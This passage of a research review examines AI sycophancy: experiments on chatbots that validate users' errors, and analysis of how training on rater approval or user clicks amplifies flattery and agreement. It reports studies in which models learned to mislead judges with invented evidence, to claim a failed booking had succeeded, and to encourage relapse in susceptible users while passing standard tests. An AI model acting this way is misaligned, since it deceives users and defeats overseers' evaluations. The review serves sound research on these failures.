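In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who generally trusted chatbots more accepted more of both the wrong and the right answers. Each one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a right one. People with more trust were also much less likely to open an ordinary web page to check. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers asked about trust after the task, so some participants' responses may have reflected what they learned during it.

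Chatbot literacy was more promising. The researchers measured it by asking people how well they understood terms such as "hallucination", "token" and "prompt". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of finding the right answer were about 1.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of literacy, with no comparable drop when it was right. Literate participants didn't check more often, and they weren't reliably less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer. They may have been better at judging the information they found elsewhere. Participants who felt familiar with a topic accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers and found fewer of the right ones.

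Among the Indian health workers, those with less experience followed 97.4% of the friendly chatbot's advice on the difficult questions, and more experienced workers were more cautious overall, but the differences weren't statistically significant. One new worker preferred the health department's version because she hadn't yet met most of the colleagues whose stories the friendly chatbot told, which suggests why experience might matter less than it seems.

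## Experiments in which the assistant endorses the user's own mistake

In the other version of the saver's story, she is the one who states the false rule about IRA limits, and the assistant agrees with her. Several experiments have tested how people are affected when an assistant endorses their mistakes, though most varied the assistant's agreement rather than its praise.

### Debugging with a chatbot that never corrects

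In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with some training in machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each containing four errors the researchers had planted. One program classified people as high or low earners, and the other classified wines as high or low quality. Students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program. Each student used a chatbot that validated misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other.

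Before either chatbot replied, another AI model that had seen the solutions listed the student's beliefs and misconceptions. Given this list, the underlying GPT-4.1 model corrected mistakes without further instruction. The researchers told the validating version to affirm the student's beliefs, provide code that matched them and never hint at a better answer.

The wine program was too restricted, and the researchers' solution loosened it by raising a setting called C from its default of 1 to 100. They anticipated that students might mistakenly think the program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. A common remedy for overfitting is to lower C, which restricts the program further. The validating chatbot is instructed to agree with a student who asks how to stop the overfitting and to give her code that lowers C.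 If she runs the code, she moves further from the solution while believing that an expert has confirmed her diagnosis.

One student's real session on the wine program went similarly. The student asked a question that contained a misconception, and the validating chatbot confirmed the misconception and wrote irrelevant code. The student then spent several turns trying and failing to get the code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

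Bo and colleagues scored the repairs on a scale where 0% was the faulty program's performance and 100% was that of a program with every error fixed. Students improved their programs by 49.3% on average with the correcting chatbot and by 4.8% with the validating one. Individual results varied widely, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

Students overrelied on the chatbot, meaning they made a wrong change to their code on its recommendation, in 47.4% of interactions with the validating chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. They relied on the two chatbots about equally often and put misconceptions into a similar share of their questions. The main difference was that the validating chatbot gave them more wrong advice to follow. The experiment therefore shows that agreement can worsen the advice people get, but not that it makes them more willing to accept a given piece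 of bad advice.

The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. When their initial beliefs were wrong, the correcting chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, and the validating one made no detectable difference. Neither chatbot reliably changed their confidence in beliefs that were already right. Correction didn't always work. One student dismissed a correct warning about overfitting in the income program and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because of that warning.

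Bo and colleagues report that 71% of the students (17 of 24) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed their own questions for the poor answers. The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but thought they had improved their program more with the correcting one.

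The researchers intended to vary agreement, not flattery, but they didn't remove praise entirely. In their illustration, the validating chatbot tells a student "your insight is well-founded", while the correcting one opens with "Great idea" before turning to the misconceptions. An automated test also found that the chatbots' replies to mistaken questions differed in tone. The performance gap may be a different size in ordinary use, because the researchers encouraged students to state their hypotheses, and the list of misconceptions made the correcting chatbot unusually good at spotting errors.

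### True examples that support a false belief

An assistant can strengthen a mistaken belief without stating anything false. If the saver asks about her plan, the assistant might tell her that traditional and Roth IRAs are separate accounts with different tax rules, and that people can pay into both in the same year. All of this is true, but it leaves out the contribution limit that the two accounts share.

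Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that evidence chosen to fit a person's hypothesis would mislead her even if she were perfectly rational. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, her confidence in a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *d* should be proportional to p(d|h) × p(h), where p(h) is her confidence beforehand and p(d|h) is the probability of seeing *d* if *h* is true. This works when the evidence is a fair sample of the world. If an assistant picks evidence to fit her hypothesis and she takes it for a fair sample, the same formula makes her more confident whether or not she is right.

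In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle in which people see the sequence 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind it. Suppose the true rule is "any three even numbers", using only numbers from 1 to 20. A player thinks this rule and "even numbers rising by two" are equally likely. The true rule permits 1,000 sequences, counting different orders and repeats, while the narrower rule permits only eight. A sequence drawn at random from the 1,000 would break the narrower rule 99.2% of the time, and the player would then abandon that rule.

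But if she tells a sycophantic assistant that she favours the narrower rule, it might show her 8-10-12. That sequence has a 1 in 8 chance under the narrower rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the true one, so it is 125 times as likely under the narrower rule. Seeing it raises her confidence in the wrong rule from 50% to 99.2%. The example does fit the true rule, and her reasoning is sound except that she assumes the assistant chose the example without regard to her guess.

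A player who favoured the true rule would see examples drawn from all 1,000 sequences, and would almost always learn that the narrower rule was wrong. If half of the players favoured each rule, their average confidence in the narrower one would still be exactly 50% after the example. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when people pick hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think them, sycophantic evidence leaves the average belief in every hypothesis unchanged, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though individuals become more certain.

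They tested the idea on 557 people, who played three rounds of the puzzle with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups. In each round, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
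| Show even numbers that break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% | No figure given |
| Show even numbers that fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the game, with no other instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The changes in confidence match the prediction well. People who saw only examples that fitted their rule became more confident, even though few of them had found the right one. The evidence on whether people found the right rule is more mixed. People who saw random examples found it about five times as often as those with the default chatbot, but the difference between people who saw fitting examples (8.4% found it) and those who saw contradicting ones (14.1%) could be due to chance.

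The enthusiastic chatbot comes closest to a test of praise. Batista and Griffiths told it to make people feel intelligent and correct, but let it choose the examples. If compliments alone kept people from finding the rule, its users should have found it less often than users of the default chatbot. They found it twice as often, though with roughly a hundred people in each group, that difference could be chance. The comparison is also weak evidence because the default chatbot may have praised people too.

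### Validation with and without facts

A sycophantic chatbot usually validates the user and selects evidence for her view in the same reply. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants in total, and tried to separate these two behaviors in the last one (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*).

In one experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, some with one that questioned it and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points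 more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group, and the chatbot without special instructions did not reliably make them more extreme. A second experiment added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o.

These shifts are small and followed brief conversations, which may be why Naveed and Fain detected no effect of persona on changes of opinion among only 200 people. Attitudes to gun control also can't be scored as right or wrong, so a more extreme attitude isn't necessarily more mistaken.

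The third experiment, with 1,183 people, again compared validating and disagreeable chatbots, but this time some versions of each supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. People who used the validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who used the disagreeable one when the chatbots supplied facts, but there was no detectable difference in extremity when they didn't. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

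This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which the choice of evidence is enough to raise people's confidence. It also counts against the idea that people become surer of a view just because someone is nice to them. But the chatbots that gave no facts validated or challenged political opinions, which people may hold too firmly for a pleasant conversation to affect. Someone with only a vague idea of IRA limits might be easier to influence.

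Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think they were above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Validation could therefore affect later decisions by raising self-confidence, even if it doesn't change the user's opinion on the topic discussed. The saver might think more highly of her financial judgement and be less inclined to check her next idea. The experiments didn't measure later decisions of this kind.

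### Quarrels and the other person's side

Quarrels have no answer key, but the judgement of outsiders can serve as a rough standard. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took many of its cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", seems to mean percentage points, because a 49% increase on the human rate of 39% would give only 58%. On 2,000 forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the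 models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The comparison depends on the human advisers, whose replies to the general questions Cheng and colleagues took from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns. Those replies may be blunter than advice from the saver's friends. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the rates are for an older generation of assistants.

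Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the average rating with endorsement minus the average with criticism, on seven-point scales.

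| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with style varied (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's supposed source varied (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those the AI had endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those it had criticised. Endorsement also made people trust the AI more. In the live chat and the experiment on style, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

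Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of each gap came from endorsement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. The real conflicts also had no independent judgment of who was right, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

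Selective information is again one possible explanation. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A user who tells only her side of a quarrel and gets a reply about only that side learns nothing that could change her mind, like a player who sees only number sequences that fit her guess.

The experiment on style is the most relevant to flattery because it varied style separately from endorsement. Some participants read a warm, human-like reply with emotion, informality and a sense of personal connection, and others read a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no statistically significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't reliably change the effect of endorsement. The margin of error on the endorsement result was about plus or minus 0.3 points. If the estimate for style was about as precise,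 the experiment could have missed a small effect but probably not one close to two points.

In the other experiment on imagined conflicts, participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the endorsement influenced both groups about equally.

### Endorsement as evidence about flattery

These experiments provide good evidence that endorsement preserves errors and can make people surer of them, but flattery may not have the same effect. When a chatbot confirms a student's wrong diagnosis, she has a reason to keep it because she considers the chatbot knowledgeable. A compliment on her intelligence isn't evidence that the diagnosis is right. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth on its own, and Rathje and colleagues came close to doing the same with validation, but neither experiment varied compliments alone.

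One reply is that users experience endorsement as flattery, whatever researchers call it. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a worried user, "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you." This flatters her conduct, though not her character or abilities, and the second sentence comes close to praise. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry says of such comments that "it makes us feel good". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes sycophantic AI as a source of "emotional and esteem support". On this view, an experiment on endorsement is also an experiment on flattery, because both give the user the same feeling.

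*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI use, suggests that feeling understood and validated may itself increase a chatbot's influence on a user's beliefs, whatever the chatbot is validating. If so, a compliment could help entrench a false belief without addressing it.

If this account is right, validation should change beliefs even when it adds no new information. Rathje and colleagues tested something close to this in their third experiment. People enjoyed validation more, but it made no detectable difference to how extreme their attitudes were. The students in Bo and colleagues' study enjoyed the two chatbots about equally but did far worse with the validating one, so enjoyment is unlikely to explain the gap. However, these experiments used single sessions, while people who develop delusions may talk to a chatbot for weeks, and the feeling of validation could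 matter more over that time.

Flattery and endorsement may usually occur together, in which case it matters little in practice which one does the harm. Some evidence links a pleasant manner to agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotion. A user who chooses an assistant for its friendliness may therefore get one that is more likely to confirm her mistakes.

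This is a good reason to be wary of a flattering assistant, since one that compliments users may also agree with them too readily. But it does not show that the compliments cause people to accept errors, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' work suggests that praise and agreement can occur separately.

The saver's original case is even harder to settle with this evidence, because the error came from the assistant. Endorsement could matter indirectly, by building the kind of trust that people placed in Pescetelli and Yeung's agreeable advisers. Cheng and colleagues showed that endorsement raises trust in a chatbot, but they didn't test whether people then accepted a new false claim from it.

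Removing a chatbot's compliments would not necessarily stop it from endorsing a user's mistake. If a developer deleted every compliment from Bo and colleagues' validating chatbot, a student who misdiagnosed the wine program would still get code that lowered C. A chatbot that praised her question but told her to raise C would help her fix the program.

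## Whether training on user approval favours flattering errors

The saver's assistant might have combined a compliment with a false tax rule by chance, but training on user approval may also have made such replies more common. A user who misses the mistake may still approve of the reply because of the compliment.

The suspicion that training on user approval favours flattering errors combines two claims. The first is that people like praise, so training on their approval adds it to right and wrong answers alike. The second, which can be called masking, is that praise raises approval of wrong answers more than right ones because it keeps people from noticing the mistakes. A general liking for praise would make an assistant more flattering without making it wrong more often, whereas masking would also preserve errors that training would otherwise remove.

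### How training enlarges a small preference

The formula that links reward scores to preferences, 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), can also be used to calculate score differences from preferences. If people prefer the version of an answer that includes praise with probability p, the praise adds ln(p/(1 − p)) points to the score. It adds nothing if p is 50%, and about 0.41 points if p is 60%.

If the company's training works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. A small β therefore allows a large change. When we compare the praised and plain versions of the same answer, everything cancels except the value of the praise:

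odds of praise after training = odds of praise before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The numbers in this table are invented, with praise in 10% of the original model's right answers and 10% of its wrong answers.

| Type of answer | Raters prefer the praised version | Praise before training | Praise after training, β = 0.1 | Praise after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 10% | 45% | 12% |
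| Wrong | 60% | 10% | 86% | 14% |

For right answers, the odds that the assistant praises the user start at 1 to 9. Raters prefer praise by odds of 55 to 45, or about 1.22. With β at 0.1, training raises this figure to the tenth power, which gives 7.4, so the new odds are 7.4 to 9, or about 45%. For wrong answers, the raters' odds are 1.5, which becomes about 58 when raised to the tenth power, so the new odds are 58 to 9, or about 86%. A five-point difference in raters' preferences therefore becomes a difference of about 41 points in how often the assistant praises. With β at 1, the difference is only about two points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how hard the company trains.

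Masking also changes how many errors remain after training. Suppose the original model is wrong 20% of the time, and raters who see a compliment can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The preferences in the table then imply that raters prefer a plain right answer to a plain wrong one about 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, training reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 12%. If praise made wrong answers no more appealing to raters than it made right ones, the same training would reduce the share to about 3%. In this example, masking leaves nearly four times as many errors, and most of them come with a compliment.

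The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches its theoretical optimum, and that raters can't easily check the answers. An expert who knows the contribution limit would reject the false rule with or without a compliment, and might find the compliment suspicious, in which case praise would help a wrong answer less than a right one. A company could also check answers automatically and give every wrong one a low score. That would stop masking, but the assistant could still learn to add flattery to correct answers.

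Ratings may also depend on whether the rater is the person being praised. A paid rater usually reads compliments meant for someone else, and in Vonk's research onlookers judged a flatterer less favourably than the target did. Training on users' clicks might therefore reward praise more than training on paid raters' choices does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under this kind of training, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the original model's replies that show it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than its replies that don't. They apply the result to agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof would work equally well for praise. The result implies that such training can't amplify a behaviour the original model never shows.

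It also implies that strong dislikes count for more than mild likes. When training is light, the direction of change depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply in a given comparison, rather than on how often they choose it overall. Suppose raters choose it 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the error is blatant. They choose agreement slightly more than half the time overall, but the average is slightly negative, so light training would make agreement rarer.

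### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed data that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train assistants to be helpful. They used 23 features of each pair of responses to predict which one the rater had chosen, and were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. This is evidence that preference data reward agreement, though it doesn't show that they reward compliments.

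A much larger analysis produced weaker and more mixed results. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how far responses in three datasets validated what the user had said. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection, in which paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users ask a question and vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries.

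The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more validating response in a pair was preferred than the less validating one. The last three columns split the comparisons by what the user had claimed.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Accurate factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
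| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Excluding the many pairs that were equally validating, raters chose the more validating response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These figures are similar to the hypothetical 55% and 60% used in the calculation, so the modest preference it requires is plausible. But the responses also differed in accuracy, length and many other ways, and raters may have preferred them for those reasons rather than for the validation.

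If validation helped most when the user was wrong, the last column should have the largest figures. It does in Chatbot Arena, but in the other two datasets it has the smallest of the three claim types. Even in Chatbot Arena, the figure for contested moral claims is nearly as large, so voters there may simply like validation on moral subjects. The gap also does not change consistently with the stakes. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

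Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own prompts will favour agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they hold the misconceptions in those prompts. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the overall figures don't, because the paid workers in HH-RLHF favoured validation at least as much as people voting on answers to their own questions.

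None of this tests masking in the saver's original case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether the user's claim was valid, not whether the assistant had added its own error, and they measured validation rather than praise.

### How reward models and people differ

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared two versions of the same response, which removes many of the differences other than agreeableness. They started with 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to be more agreeable, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version won.

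People chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. If that were their true preference, the formula would give no increase, however hard a company trained. With 100 questions, though, a 55% preference could easily have gone undetected. The judges were also reading replies to someone else's opinion. And although the paper has "flattery" in its title, the rewriting instructions asked for validation and for mirroring the user's language. Some of the rewritten replies also contained compliments, such as "your insightful question".

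Reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, or slightly less, but often in different cases. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. A reward model can therefore match people's overall rate of choosing the agreeable version and still reward agreeable language where most people preferred the alternative.

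General-purpose AI models acting as judges chose the agreeable version much more often, about 75–85% of the time. Companies sometimes use such judges because they are cheaper than people. If a judge chose answers containing praise 80% of the time, the formula with β at 0.1 would put praise in more than 99.9% of answers. Real training wouldn't follow the formula that far, but an assistant could become much more flattering than if it were trained on people's choices.

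Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the mistake on the questions where endorsement scored higher, and less likely on the rest. The same training signal can therefore encourage sycophancy on some questions and discourage it on others.

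If raters reward praise mainly where they can't check the answer, assistants trained on their ratings should overpraise most on subjects without definite right answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern in assistants' replies to users' contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. This pattern could have other causes, since people also tend to compliment an opinion more readily than a calculation. The assistants also didn't give the worst work their warmest praise. GPT-5.4's praise rose from 0.43 on the researchers' scale for contributions that warranted the least praise to 1.87 for those that warranted the most.

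### What happens to models during training

Most of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey saw preference training as the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by following three small open models through each stage of training. An assistant first learns to predict text, then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). The developer trains it on preferences after that. The researchers ran three standard tests after each stage, covering factual corrections, opinions and personal advice.

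After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and made no difference in one. Shapira and colleagues' results offer one explanation. If the reward favours agreement on some questions and correction on others, the effects can largely cancel.

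Approval might still have influenced the models before preference training. Companies' existing assistants, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example replies, and the new models may have copied their manner. The responses that raters chose also scored higher for sycophancy, on a measure of the models' internal activity, than the ones they rejected. But the study is good evidence that developers can't assume the problem begins with preference training. It used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading assistants, and none of its tests counted compliments.

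A model can become better at winning approval for its errors without becoming more agreeable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training with rewards designed to resemble human judgement. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. Thirty-five native English speakers with experience of such questions had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

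| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people approved, before training | Wrong answers that people approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

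Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns use only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed. Judges checking programs made more mistakes on the trained model's work, even though they spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests of their own.

Masking predicts this outcome, but praise doesn't seem to have produced it. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended its wrong answers more consistently. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. On the programming task, the model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to try. Wen and colleagues didn't count compliments, and a program has little room for them. The saver might be more likely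 to accept the false rule if the assistant cited an invented IRS publication than if it praised her judgement.

### Training on users' clicks

Wen and colleagues paid their judges to be right, but users who click a thumbs-up button have no such incentive. Companies have a reason to use these clicks because they cost nothing to collect. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and traced the update's sycophancy partly to short-term feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model to win approval from users simulated by other AI models.

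In one scenario, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the assistant reported the error. After several rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which users approved of at once. The reward didn't include what would happen when the user reached the airport. Like the saver's tax rule, this was a false statement that the user couldn't immediately detect.

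Other simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, such as going back to drugs, and the assistant learned to give it. Even when only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated the rest appropriately. If real training worked the same way, an assistant could flatter mainly the people who respond to flattery, and tests on typical users would miss it. Standard sycophancy tests often missed the changes in these models.

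The experiment shows what training can do if some users approve of bad behaviour. It can't show how many real people would approve, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of praise, and in the booking scenario the assistant needed only a false statement to win approval.

### Errors as a side effect of a pleasant manner

Training could also produce flattering errors without anyone preferring them. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their warm models on replies rewritten by another AI model. The rewriting instructions, included in an earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required the rewritten replies to preserve "all factual details". The training examples were therefore meant to teach a warm manner without introducing new errors.

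The warm models still made more errors than the originals. If people approve of a pleasant manner, training on their approval could make answers less accurate as a side effect, even if raters always preferred the truth when they could see it. However, the warm models learned by imitating examples, not from approval. The instructions also asked for validation of the user's feelings, so the experiment can't show whether training a model to give compliments would have the same effect.

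The claim that raters generally prefer praise has more direct support than the claim that praise masks errors, though that support is modest and comes from studies of validation and agreement. Strictly, the masking claim has no direct support, because none of these studies compared how much raters liked praise on right answers with how much they liked it on wrong ones. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues do show that approval can reward errors that people fail to notice, but in their studies something other than praise hid the errors.

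### Whether training away agreement would also remove praise

Most efforts to reduce sycophancy target agreement, so they might not reduce praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues adjusted models' internal activity in experiments that indicate how separate the two behaviours are. When they strengthened agreement with false claims in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of agreement changed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. The separation was less clean in a smaller Llama model, where strengthening praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the most affected form of agreement by 7.9.

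They also tried the method on conversations in which a user kept insisting on a false belief. Strengthening agreement made the model give in earlier but didn't make it compliment the user more. A developer who measured only how often the model gave in could therefore miss any change in how much it flattered.

These experiments adjusted a finished model's activity directly, whereas training changes whatever behaviour the reward favours. If a reply's score were the sum of one part for agreement and one for praise, and the two behaviours occurred independently, penalising agreement would leave the odds of praise unchanged. In real data, replies that agree may often praise as well, in which case penalising agreement would reduce both. But an assistant that has to disagree more often might instead praise more, softening its corrections with compliments to win back approval. None of these studies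 trained a model to agree less and then counted its compliments, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

### Training remedies

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while otherwise staying as close as possible to the usual result. In the invented example, the equivalent penalty for praise would be 0.20 points on a right answer and 0.41 on a wrong one, which would keep praise in 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But a company that knew which answers were wrong could penalise the errors themselves. If it didn't know and subtracted 0.20 points for praise on any answer, about 46% of the wrong answers would still contain praise.

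Another option is to change the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on examples in which the rejected response had been made more agreeable, so that the models would learn not to favour such language. This brought the models closer to human judgement on vagueness and jargon, but not on agreeable language, where disagreement with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though that rise could be chance. The models had not favoured agreeable replies excessively before this training, so training them against such replies in general may have been the wrong correction.

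Replacing human raters with AI judges can introduce a preference of its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of instructions, and with 20 that favoured the opposite values.

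In all 20 pairs, the model trained to favour the value agreed inappropriately more often, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9% for the other model. The gap grew during training. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, while 20 values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The risk therefore seems to depend on how a judge's instructions define a virtue such as supportiveness, rather than arise from every attempt to teach one.

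Williams and colleagues tried to fix training on clicks, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the assistant from lying about the reservation, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

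Rewarding correct answers directly has better evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. A company could reward correct answers about annual contribution limits by checking replies against the IRS's published figures. Advice on how much of her savings the saver should put into a retirement account would be harder to check, since no published figure settles that.

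Training a model on questions with checkable answers does not ensure that it will answer independently of users' opinions on other subjects either. OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues followed, finished its training with a stage of this kind. Its agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research rose by 11.7 percentage points during that stage, compared with 2.2 during preference training.

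## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Evidence on how much assistants flatter people in everyday use comes from a failed ChatGPT update, tests of released models and records of real conversations. Very little of it shows whether users then accepted wrong advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI called the updated model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

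Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies on several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like them, and weights each score. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

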